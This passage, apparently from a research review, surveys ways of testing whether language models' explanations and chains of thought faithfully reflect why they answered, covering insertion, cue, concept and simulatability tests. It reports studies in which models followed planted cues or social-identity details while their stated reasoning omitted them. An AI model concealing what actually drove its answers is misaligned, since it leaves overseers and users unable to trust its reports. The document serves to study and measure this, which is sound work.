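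Atanasova and colleagues also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. Using both kinds of insertion, they found an unfaithful explanation for 31% to 37% of the inference examples, 49% to 59% of the common-sense questions and 43% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on how they set up the target model. They checked 800 examples by hand and found no explanation that paraphrased the inserted word.

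These percentages don't estimate how often the models' explanations are unfaithful. The search tries many insertions per example and counts the example as a failure if any one of them fails, so a longer search would find more failures. But an example can't fail if no insertion changes its label. An inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues argue that the explanation should mention the word even then, because the answer changed when they inserted it.

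### Weighing mentions by the size of the change

A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since the inserted word will always be there. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out this loophole, and also that the test counts an insertion as important only if it changes the label. An insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% therefore counts, but one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

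Their correlational counterfactual test measures the impact of each insertion by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after it,

$$I=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\lvert P(y)-Q(y)\rvert$$

where $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of label $y$. With two labels, the shift from 49% to 51% has an impact of 0.02 and the shift from 1% to 49% has an impact of 0.48. For each insertion $i$, $M_i$ is 1 if the explanation contains the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between impact and mention:

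$$\mathrm{CCT}=\frac{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)(M_i-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. Repeating the input no longer helps, because $M_i$ is then always 1 and cannot vary with the impact. Mentioning words at random gives an expected correlation of zero. To score higher, an explainer must be more likely to mention words that mattered than words that didn't, which requires some information about the target model.

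The two tests can disagree sharply. Siegel and colleagues gave Llama 2 models 20 worked examples with human explanations, then inserted random adjectives and adverbs. The table shows results for the largest model (70 billion parameters) when it answered first and then explained its answer.

| Task | Omitted a word that changed the label | Correlation of mention and impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 29.3% | 0.411 |
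| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Common-sense sentence pairs | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for the common-sense questions score best of the three on the older measure but worst on the correlation. They repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

The correlation has its own bias. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) traced it to the rarity of insertions that change the label. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 inserted words change the label. A terse explainer mentions 50% of those 20 words and 5% of the other 980, while a wordy one mentions 90% and 45%. Both mention the words that changed the label 45 percentage points more often than the others. But if impact is 1 for a changed label and 0 otherwise, the correlation is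 0.27 for the terse explainer and 0.13 for the wordy one, because the wordy one's many needless mentions outweigh its extra correct ones.

Their alternative asks the model for explanations of five different lengths. It plots the share of important words mentioned against the share of unimportant ones at each length, and takes the area under the curve. Random mentions give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. Each explainer in the example would score 0.725 on its own. Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models and found that larger models within a family scored higher. They warn against relying on this trend, because on simple common-sense tasks an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones that people like to hear. The trend may not hold where a model's real reasons are ones that people would not like to hear.

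### Deriving the test from the explanation

An experimenter can also start from the explanation and work out what it implies for a new input, as Atanasova and colleagues did in a second test. One model judged that a group of people talking outside a building were not necessarily "having a chat before going into the work building", and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it judged that the second sentence follows from the first, contradicting its explanation.

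*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into rules for natural language inference. The method extracts a relation between two terms from the explanation, uses it to rewrite the hypothesis, and derives the label that the target model should give for the new hypothesis.

| Original label | Relation in the explanation | Change to the hypothesis | Expected label |
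|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A is the same as B | Put B in place of A | Entailment |
| Contradiction | A is not B | Put B in place of A | Entailment |
| Neutral | A does not imply B | Write one version with A and one with B | Entailment for A, neutral for B |

For example, if the hypothesis is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", the new hypothesis is "The animal is barking at the girl." A model that accepted the original should accept this too. The score is 1 minus the distance between the model's probabilities for the new hypothesis and the expected label. GPT-Neo, a language model, rewrites the hypotheses, guided by a few handwritten examples, because fixed text patterns rarely produced a usable hypothesis from human explanations of neutral labels.

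This test depends on what the explanation claims, unlike a search for inserted words, but its rules assume that the explanation gives a sufficient reason for the label. Suppose a picture shows a sleeping dog, the hypothesis is "A cat is running", and the explanation for the contradiction is "A cat is not a dog." Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives "A dog is running", which still contradicts the picture, so this correct but incomplete explanation fails the test. The logic can also fail when a sentence contains a negation, since "No dog is barking" doesn't imply "No animal is barking", although a dog is an animal.

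### Cues and the reasoning that hides them

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers tend to take this chain of thought as an explanation of the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested such explanations by adding cues to prompts. A cue is text that may sway the answer, such as a user's opinion or a suggested answer. They found that models such as GPT-3.5 followed the cues but gave other reasons for their answers.

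Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. One exam question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the model correctly answers "Mississippian". With "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B" in the prompt, it switches to B, "Hohokam". A second model then judges whether the chain of thought indicates that the cue changed the answer, rather than just repeating the professor's opinion. In one chain that met this standard, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice.

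The table shows how often models reported the influence of four cues when they switched to the suggested answer. The last column gives the highest rate among the models without this training.

| Cue | QwQ-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square that marks the right answer in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
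| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it earlier | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model reported that this had changed its answer. In any of these tests, a few of the changed answers may be unrelated to the cue, since models changed 1% to 5% of their answers even without it.

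Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of cue, including answers hidden in the prompt's metadata and answers the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a cue swayed the model, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models with the same six kinds of cue and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did.

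Figures from different studies are not directly comparable, because they depend on which cues were used and what counted as an admission. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on which text the judge reads. Reasoning models usually produce a long reasoning text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of cases the reasoning acknowledged the cue but the answer didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. Some answers had reached a length limit, which may have inflated the 55.4% figure, but a user who sees only the answer will still miss many admissions.

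Models without reasoning training still seem almost never to mention what influenced their answers. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) ran a keyword search on 109 chains of thought from Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models, all from cases where a user's opinion had swayed the answer to a knowledge question. The search flagged only two, and neither actually mentioned the opinion.

### Is leaving out a cue unfaithful?

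Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought must compress a large computation into a few sentences, so it may leave out a cue and still be accurate about the rest. In their own cue tests on three small models, at least 80% of the answers swayed by a cue came with reasoning that never mentioned it. They then sampled many chains for the same questions. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two Llama models. They take this as evidence that many single chains are merely incomplete.

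The increase is weak evidence for that, because the chance of at least one mention grows with the number of attempts. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should increase in the same way for every cue, whereas more samples hardly increased mentions of black squares or metadata. But this would also happen if models almost never mentioned those two cues. Users also normally read only one chain.

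Their other experiment asks whether a chain that omits the cue still passes on its influence. They take the chain $c_h$ that the model wrote with the cue in the prompt, place it after the original prompt $x$, which has no cue, and compare the probability $p_h$ of the suggested answer with its probability after the original chain $c$:

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\bigr]$$

For the professor's opinion, this indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The cue therefore shaped the reasoning and the reasoning affected the answer, rather than the models picking the suggested answer and writing unrelated reasoning afterwards. The chain is faithful in this sense, but a reader can't tell from it whether the professor's opinion mattered. The judge model in these experiments was also unreliable. Only 36% of the chains it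 marked as mentioning the cue did so, and it missed 69% of the chains that mentioned it. However, the results of two other faithfulness tests held up when Zaman and Srivastava kept only chains that contained none of the cue's words.

### Testing concepts instead of words

A cue test can find only influences that someone thought to plant. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, look for influences already present in a question by varying every concept they can identify in it. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

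In the full method, GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to change or remove each one. The target model answers every version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept $C$ is the average change in the distribution of answers:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathbb{C}'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\Vert\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values of the concept, $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question with value $c'$ in place of $c$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, for the original and rewritten questions, that present the concept as an influence on the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question. Unlike the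 insertion tests, this measure uses explanations of the original question. A correlation computed from one question is unstable when the question has few concepts, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest of the three, scored highest both times, contrary to the trend that Siegel and colleagues found. But the uncertainty is large enough that, on the bias questions, the 90% intervals for GPT-3.5 (0.42 to 1.00) and GPT-4o (0.24 to 0.86) overlap.

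The results for individual concepts are more informative than these scores. One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks who is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the GPT models attributed this to the ambiguity of the question. But when GPT-4o edited the question to remove the men's wealth, both GPT models frequently chose the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models cautious when a question mentions social identity, and that the explanations conceal this. A high correlation does not rule out the kind of omission an auditor is looking for, since GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 here even though wealth had a large effect on its answers and only 2% of its explanations mentioned it.

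In a medical example, a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice arrives at the hospital alert but anorexic, and refuses treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's choice of long-term treatment (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. The method is weak when concepts are correlated, because if two details in a case imply the same thing, removing only one may not change the answer, and an explanation that correctly cites them will look unfaithful.

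### Highlights, and the problem of odd inputs

A highlight marks some words as mattering more than others, so it can be tested in a similar way. The usual test deletes the highlighted words and measures how far the target model's confidence falls. Hase and colleagues (2021) object that deletion produces texts unlike any the model saw in training. Deleting "terrible" from the restaurant review leaves "The food was average, but the service was." If the label changes, the cause may be the missing complaint or the broken sentence. The model's response to such a text may depend on chance details of its training, such as the random numbers it started from, so a highlight can score well by predicting a response that has little to do with how the model handles ordinary reviews.

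Hase and colleagues propose including texts with missing words in the target model's training, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. This addresses the objection directly, but it requires control over the training, and the explanations apply to the model trained this way, not to one already in use. Another test, ROAR, masks the highlighted words in the training data and retrains the model. If accuracy falls, the words contained information that the others didn't. However, the retrained model may learn to rely on words that the original ignored, so the result is better evidence about the data than about the original model.

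The alternative is to replace words so that the text remains natural. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) does this for question answering, where deletion is especially unhelpful because a question missing a key word may have no right answer, and there may be no reason to expect any particular one. In the paper's example, a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether two films are both documentaries. The paper then changes what the passage says about the films, for instance by making one a romance, and records the model's answers. These answers suggest that the model wasn't relying on both films being documentaries. A good highlight should lead a reader to the same conclusion, so one that puts most of its weight on the two mentions of "documentary" is misleading, even if it looks sensible.

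Natural replacements take more work, and they can change more than one thing at once, as the edited restaurant reviews did. Naturalness is also a matter of degree. Siegel and colleagues (2025) kept only the 5% of random insertions that a language model rated most natural, after finding many odd sentences among the top 20%. Some of the remaining insertions still had effects that no reader would expect. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building" in a description of a man sweeping the ground moved Qwen 2.5 72B from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment" on whether he was outdoors. The model's explanation was that sweeping implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish". That omission is a failure of the explanation, but it may tell us more about the model's sensitivity to unusual wording than about how it explains its ordinary answers.

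### Mentioning a factor without saying how it mattered

Tests that search for a word give the same credit to every explanation that contains it. Suppose that inserting "above" changes the restaurant review's label from negative to neutral, and the new explanation is "The food was above average and the service was terrible." This passes without indicating whether the food raised or lowered the label. "The food was above average, which is disappointing" would pass too. Siegel and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an illogical explanation can do well if it contains the right words. The concept-level test also misses the direction of an effect, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures only its size. An explanation in which the nurse's gender counted against her would score as well as one in which it counted in her favour. A test that makes someone predict the target model's next answer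 from the explanation would distinguish these two explanations.

Even when the direction of a cue's effect is obvious, a chain of thought can mention the cue without stating that it affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only chains that state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. One of its scenarios concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, with a cue about whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had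 to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when the text summarised it. Gema and colleagues note that even a stated decision doesn't establish that the stated reasoning produced the answer.

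## Scoring an explanation by the predictions it makes possible

An experimenter can score an explanation by giving it to a simulator instead of searching it for a word. The simulator is a person or model that reads the explanation and predicts the target model's answer to another input. The experimenter then runs the target model on that input to check the prediction.

Researchers usually trace this way of judging explanations to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. Later work distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the simulator gets an input and an explanation and predicts the target model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator is also given that answer and predicts the model's answer to a changed input.

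In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on people, using classifiers for text and tabular data, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME, which approximates a classifier near one input with a simple linear model, helped people predict the classifier's answers on tabular data, and a method based on prototypes helped in the counterfactual tests. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

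### Subtracting what the simulator could guess anyway

A simulator can often predict a model's answer without an explanation. Most people would expect a good language model to answer "no" to "Can penguins fly?", whatever they had read about its reasoning. Experimenters can allow for this by having the simulator predict each answer with and without the explanation, and crediting the explanation only with the difference in accuracy.

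In forward simulation, an explanation can do well on this comparison by leaking the answer. Suppose a classifier labels a restaurant review negative and explains, "The review is negative because of the service." A simulator who has to predict the label of that same review can copy the word "negative", so the explanation produces a large gain even if the service had no effect on the label. One sign of leakage is that a simulator can guess the answer from the explanation alone. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that controls for leakage and trained models to write explanations that score well on it.

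Changing the input removes the simplest kind of leakage, because any answer stated in the explanation is for the original question. But the explanation can still contain facts that answer the new question.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure for free-text explanations that several later studies adapted. The paper applied it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on the task of choosing which of two replies to a post people prefer. The procedure has four steps.

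1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer, either by reasoning first or by justifying the answer afterwards.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the explanation and write new questions that it should help to answer, ten for each StrategyQA explanation and six for each explanation on the other task.
3. The simulator decides whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, implies an answer to each new question. Questions for which it implies nothing drop out.
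4. The target model answers the remaining questions, and the experimenter compares its answers with the simulator's predictions.

Simulators may fill gaps with common sense, but they must follow the explanation wherever it applies, even if they know it is false. Chen and colleagues used crowdworkers as simulators for StrategyQA and GPT-4 for the other task. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, though neither rate was high.

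The procedure yields two scores:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x')=f(x')\bigr],\qquad \text{generality}=1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\alpha(x',x'')\bigr]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the simulator's prediction, $f(x')$ the target model's answer, and $\alpha$ the similarity between two different questions in the set. Precision is the share of correct predictions. Generality is high when an explanation applies to a varied set of questions.

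For example, suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains, "All birds can fly." The new questions are whether sparrows, owls, penguins and ostriches can fly, and whether eagles eat fish. The question about fish is excluded because the explanation doesn't imply an answer to it, and the simulator has to predict "yes" for the other four. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and owls and "no" for penguins and ostriches, precision is 2/4, or 0.5. One way to measure similarity is to ignore common words such as "can" and divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words they contain. "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one word out of three, as does every other pair, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

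The explanation "All eagles can fly" would apply only to questions such as "Can bald eagles fly?" and "Can golden eagles fly?" If the model answers "yes" to both, precision is 1. The questions share two words out of four, so generality is 0.5.

Neither score accounts for what the simulator already knew. Someone who knows about birds would probably have predicted all four answers about flight correctly without an explanation, so "All birds can fly" reduced their accuracy from 100% to 50%. They would have been right about the eagles too, so the explanation with perfect precision did not improve their predictions.

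Precision was between 77% and 84% on StrategyQA and between 85% and 93% on the other task. GPT-4's explanations were about six points more precise than GPT-3.5's, and reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than a justification written afterwards. As a check, Chen and colleagues forced the models to justify the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure can therefore detect very bad explanations, but without a control we don't know how much the explanations contribute to the roughly 80% precision in ordinary cases.

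Some of the explanations that failed were sensible. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how factually correct and logical the explanations were. They compared four explanations of each question, one for each combination of model and method, and found an average correlation of only 0.012 between the ratings and precision. The correlation between raters was 0.388. Random error may have lowered the measured correlation between ratings and precision, because each explanation's precision depends on only five or six usable questions. But the result agrees with what Hase and Bansal found for other kinds of explanation, and suggests that training models to write explanations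 people like will not necessarily make the models more predictable.

### A benchmark on which no explanation helped

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation methods with a control without explanations, and no method beat the control on average. The benchmark has yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and flattery. Each question describes a scenario with five slots, and each slot takes one of 15 phrases. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so a simulator has to generalise.

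The questions have no objectively right answers, because otherwise an explanation could help a simulator predict the target model's answers without describing the model. For example, if the model usually gets calculus problems right, a calculus lesson would help the simulator predict its answers.

GPT-4 was the simulator. For each test question, it received ten similar training questions, each with the target model's probability of answering "yes" and an explanation of the model's answer. It received no explanation of the answer it had to predict, so the explanations could not reveal that answer directly. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, where lower is better.

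| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactual | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Free-text reason | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highlight from attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Highlight from Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a simple formula, a rough description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people who made predictions for a sample of the real questions did no better overall with explanations than without them, either.

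However, the control was hard to improve on, because the simulator already had ten examples of the target model's behaviour. A counterfactual explanation in this benchmark was the most similar training question on which the probability of "yes" differed by more than 0.2, so it gave the simulator little more than another example. The target models were also small models from 2023, and their free-text reasons could make the simulator's predictions worse. On questions about situational awareness, Vicuna's reasons raised the simulator's error from 0.12 to 0.27.

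### Predicting a summary or a piece of advice

No one can predict the exact wording of a summary, however good the explanation, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues split each explanation into separate points in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025). For example, a model might explain that its summary of a news article should cover the key event and include quotations. If a new article has both, the simulator expects both in the new summary, and precision is the share of expected points that appear. In a second task, medical advice, the new question must contain the symptoms listed in the explanation, and precision is the share of the recommended actions that appear in the new advice.

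When people judged GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. Generality was about 0.5 for summaries and 0.2 to 0.26 for advice. Precision was also higher for summaries (0.66 to 0.93) than for advice (0.46 to 0.66) in a larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can describe a skill better than they can describe decisions that depend on detailed knowledge. For example, advice about chest pain during exercise may change completely if the patient mentions a new caffeine supplement.

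The high precision for summaries may reveal little about the target models. The models were told to avoid details of the article in their explanations, and almost every competent summary covers the key event. A simulator would predict that even without an explanation, but the main results don't include a control without explanations.

Precision for advice is low partly because these explanations are hard to process. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of them into points, compared with 96% for summaries. But when Limpijankit and colleagues gave the target model its original explanation to follow, precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the low scores come from models not following their explanations.

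### Self-explanations that do help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations from all 18 models they tested improved predictions. The models, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, answered yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and decided dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For counterfactual inputs, Mayne and colleagues used other real cases from the same dataset, generally differing in at most two features, rather than having a language model write them. Five language models acted as simulators.

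Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the simulators' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of about 9.6 points out of a possible 27.5, which is an NSG of 35%. The last column of the table shows how often all five simulators made a wrong prediction after reading the explanation.

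| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All simulators wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

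Very small models gave the least helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently give better ones. No explanation could have achieved a gain of 100%, because the target models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain at 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, so most of the shortfall has another cause. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises tests of faithfulness for ignoring this variation in answers.

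Some explanations also failed despite the average gains. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, explaining that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, contradicting that principle and again choosing to kill the men. The average gain on these dilemmas was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions of its choices less accurate.

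These results are compatible with the 2025 study of decision boundaries, also led by Mayne, in which models rarely found the smallest change that would alter their answer. An explanation that cites an employee's short tenure can help a simulator predict the model's answer for a longer-serving colleague, even if the model cannot identify the exact length of service at which its answer would change.

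### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Any sensible explanation might help a simulator, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The replacements helped the simulator less than the original explanations in all five families, by between 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 for GPT-5.

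In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. They disagreed about a second employee, who had more education and had worked there longer. All five simulators predicted the answer correctly when given the model's own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

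Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can. But the borrowed explanations produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the simulators was not specific to the target model. The other explainers were also at a disadvantage because they had not learned from the target model's answers to other questions. A model may also mention tenure because it generally associates short tenure with leaving, without access to how it reached this answer.

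In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) also swapped explanations between models, this time in reading comprehension. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each about a single passage. Some of the questions had no answer in the passage. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, saw the target model's answer to one question in a pair and predicted its answer to the other.

They compared reasons written by the target model with highlights turned into sentences. A method called MExGen finds the highlights by changing parts of the input and measuring the effect on the output. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers the simulator predicted exactly.

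| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential words, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highlight reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Rewording the highlights made them more fluent, but they were much less useful than a quotation of the most influential sentence. Chains of thought helped most, but much of their benefit came from information about the passage. Llama's chains improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

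In one successful case, the simulator had to predict the target model's answer to "When was the Office of Eastern Medicine founded?" According to the chain of thought, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The simulator correctly predicted that the target model would decline to answer, but this was almost explicit in the chain of thought.

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to the user were more helpful than their chains of thought. They suggest that the chains, which were more than five times as long, may have made the useful part harder to find. A long chain is probably more useful in reading comprehension because the next question is about the same passage.

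### What the score depends on

The choice of counterfactual inputs explains some of the disagreement between studies. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain for Qwen 3 32B shrank as they allowed more features to differ between cases. They also criticise inputs that depend on facts missing from the explanation. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model compares weights to decide that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and is then asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A simulator who doesn't know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill may predict the answer wrongly even if the explanation was accurate.

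*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), an earlier paper by Hong and Roth, compares several ways of generating these questions for StrategyQA, using both people and language models as simulators. Mayne and colleagues cite its results as positive too, although the paper covers only one subject area.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the simulator. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved accuracy by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker simulators but by only about 5 for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A difference remains when the gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement. That share was 34% with Qwen 3 32B as the simulator and 23% with Gemini 3 Flash.

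Some of the improvement came from correcting the simulators' bias toward predicting a change. When the target model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. A general warning that small edits often make no difference might have produced part of this reduction.

A simulator that could already predict every answer would gain nothing from a perfectly accurate explanation, so a strong language model is an unreliable substitute for a human reader. In the study by Mills and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted answers better than people on almost every topic they compared, but free-text reasons and highlights helped people, and not GPT-4, with hiring decisions. Chen and colleagues also note that a complete list of a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but useless to a person.

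An explanation can also improve predictions while naming the wrong cause. Suppose low pay leads a model to predict that an employee will leave, but its explanation cites the employee's entry-level job. If most entry-level employees are poorly paid, the explanation will help a simulator predict the model's answers for other real employees. It would fail for a well-paid employee in an entry-level job, but the dataset may contain hardly any. An experimenter could create one by changing only the salary, much as Matton and colleagues changed single concepts. Mayne and colleagues avoided such edits because they can produce impossible cases, such as patients with inconsistent medical details. Using only real cases avoids this problem, but it can leave out the cases that would show which feature the model relied on.

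## Training a model to say how its answer would change

In their study of decision boundaries, Mayne and colleagues left open whether a language model could be trained to predict its own answers to changed inputs. In one training method, researchers run the target model on an original and a changed input, use a program to write the outcome as a sentence, and fine-tune an explainer on thousands of these sentences. The explainer may then learn to predict the outcome for inputs outside its training data.

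### From two runs to one training example

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied this recipe to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. After each question, the researchers added a cue, a hint naming a randomly chosen one of the four options. They then made the label in three steps.

1. Run the target model on the question with the hint and record its answer.
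2. Delete the hint and run the target model again.
3. Fill in one of two sentence templates, depending on whether the answers differ.

The table shows one complete training example with an invented question and a shortened instruction. In this case the target model answers A with the hint and C without it.

| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer with one letter only. |
| Question | Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars? A. Nitrogen, B. Oxygen, C. Carbon dioxide, D. Argon |
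| Cue | Hint: The answer is A |
| Query | If the hint were removed how would the assistant answer change? |
| Sentence to learn | The most likely output would change to Answer: C. |

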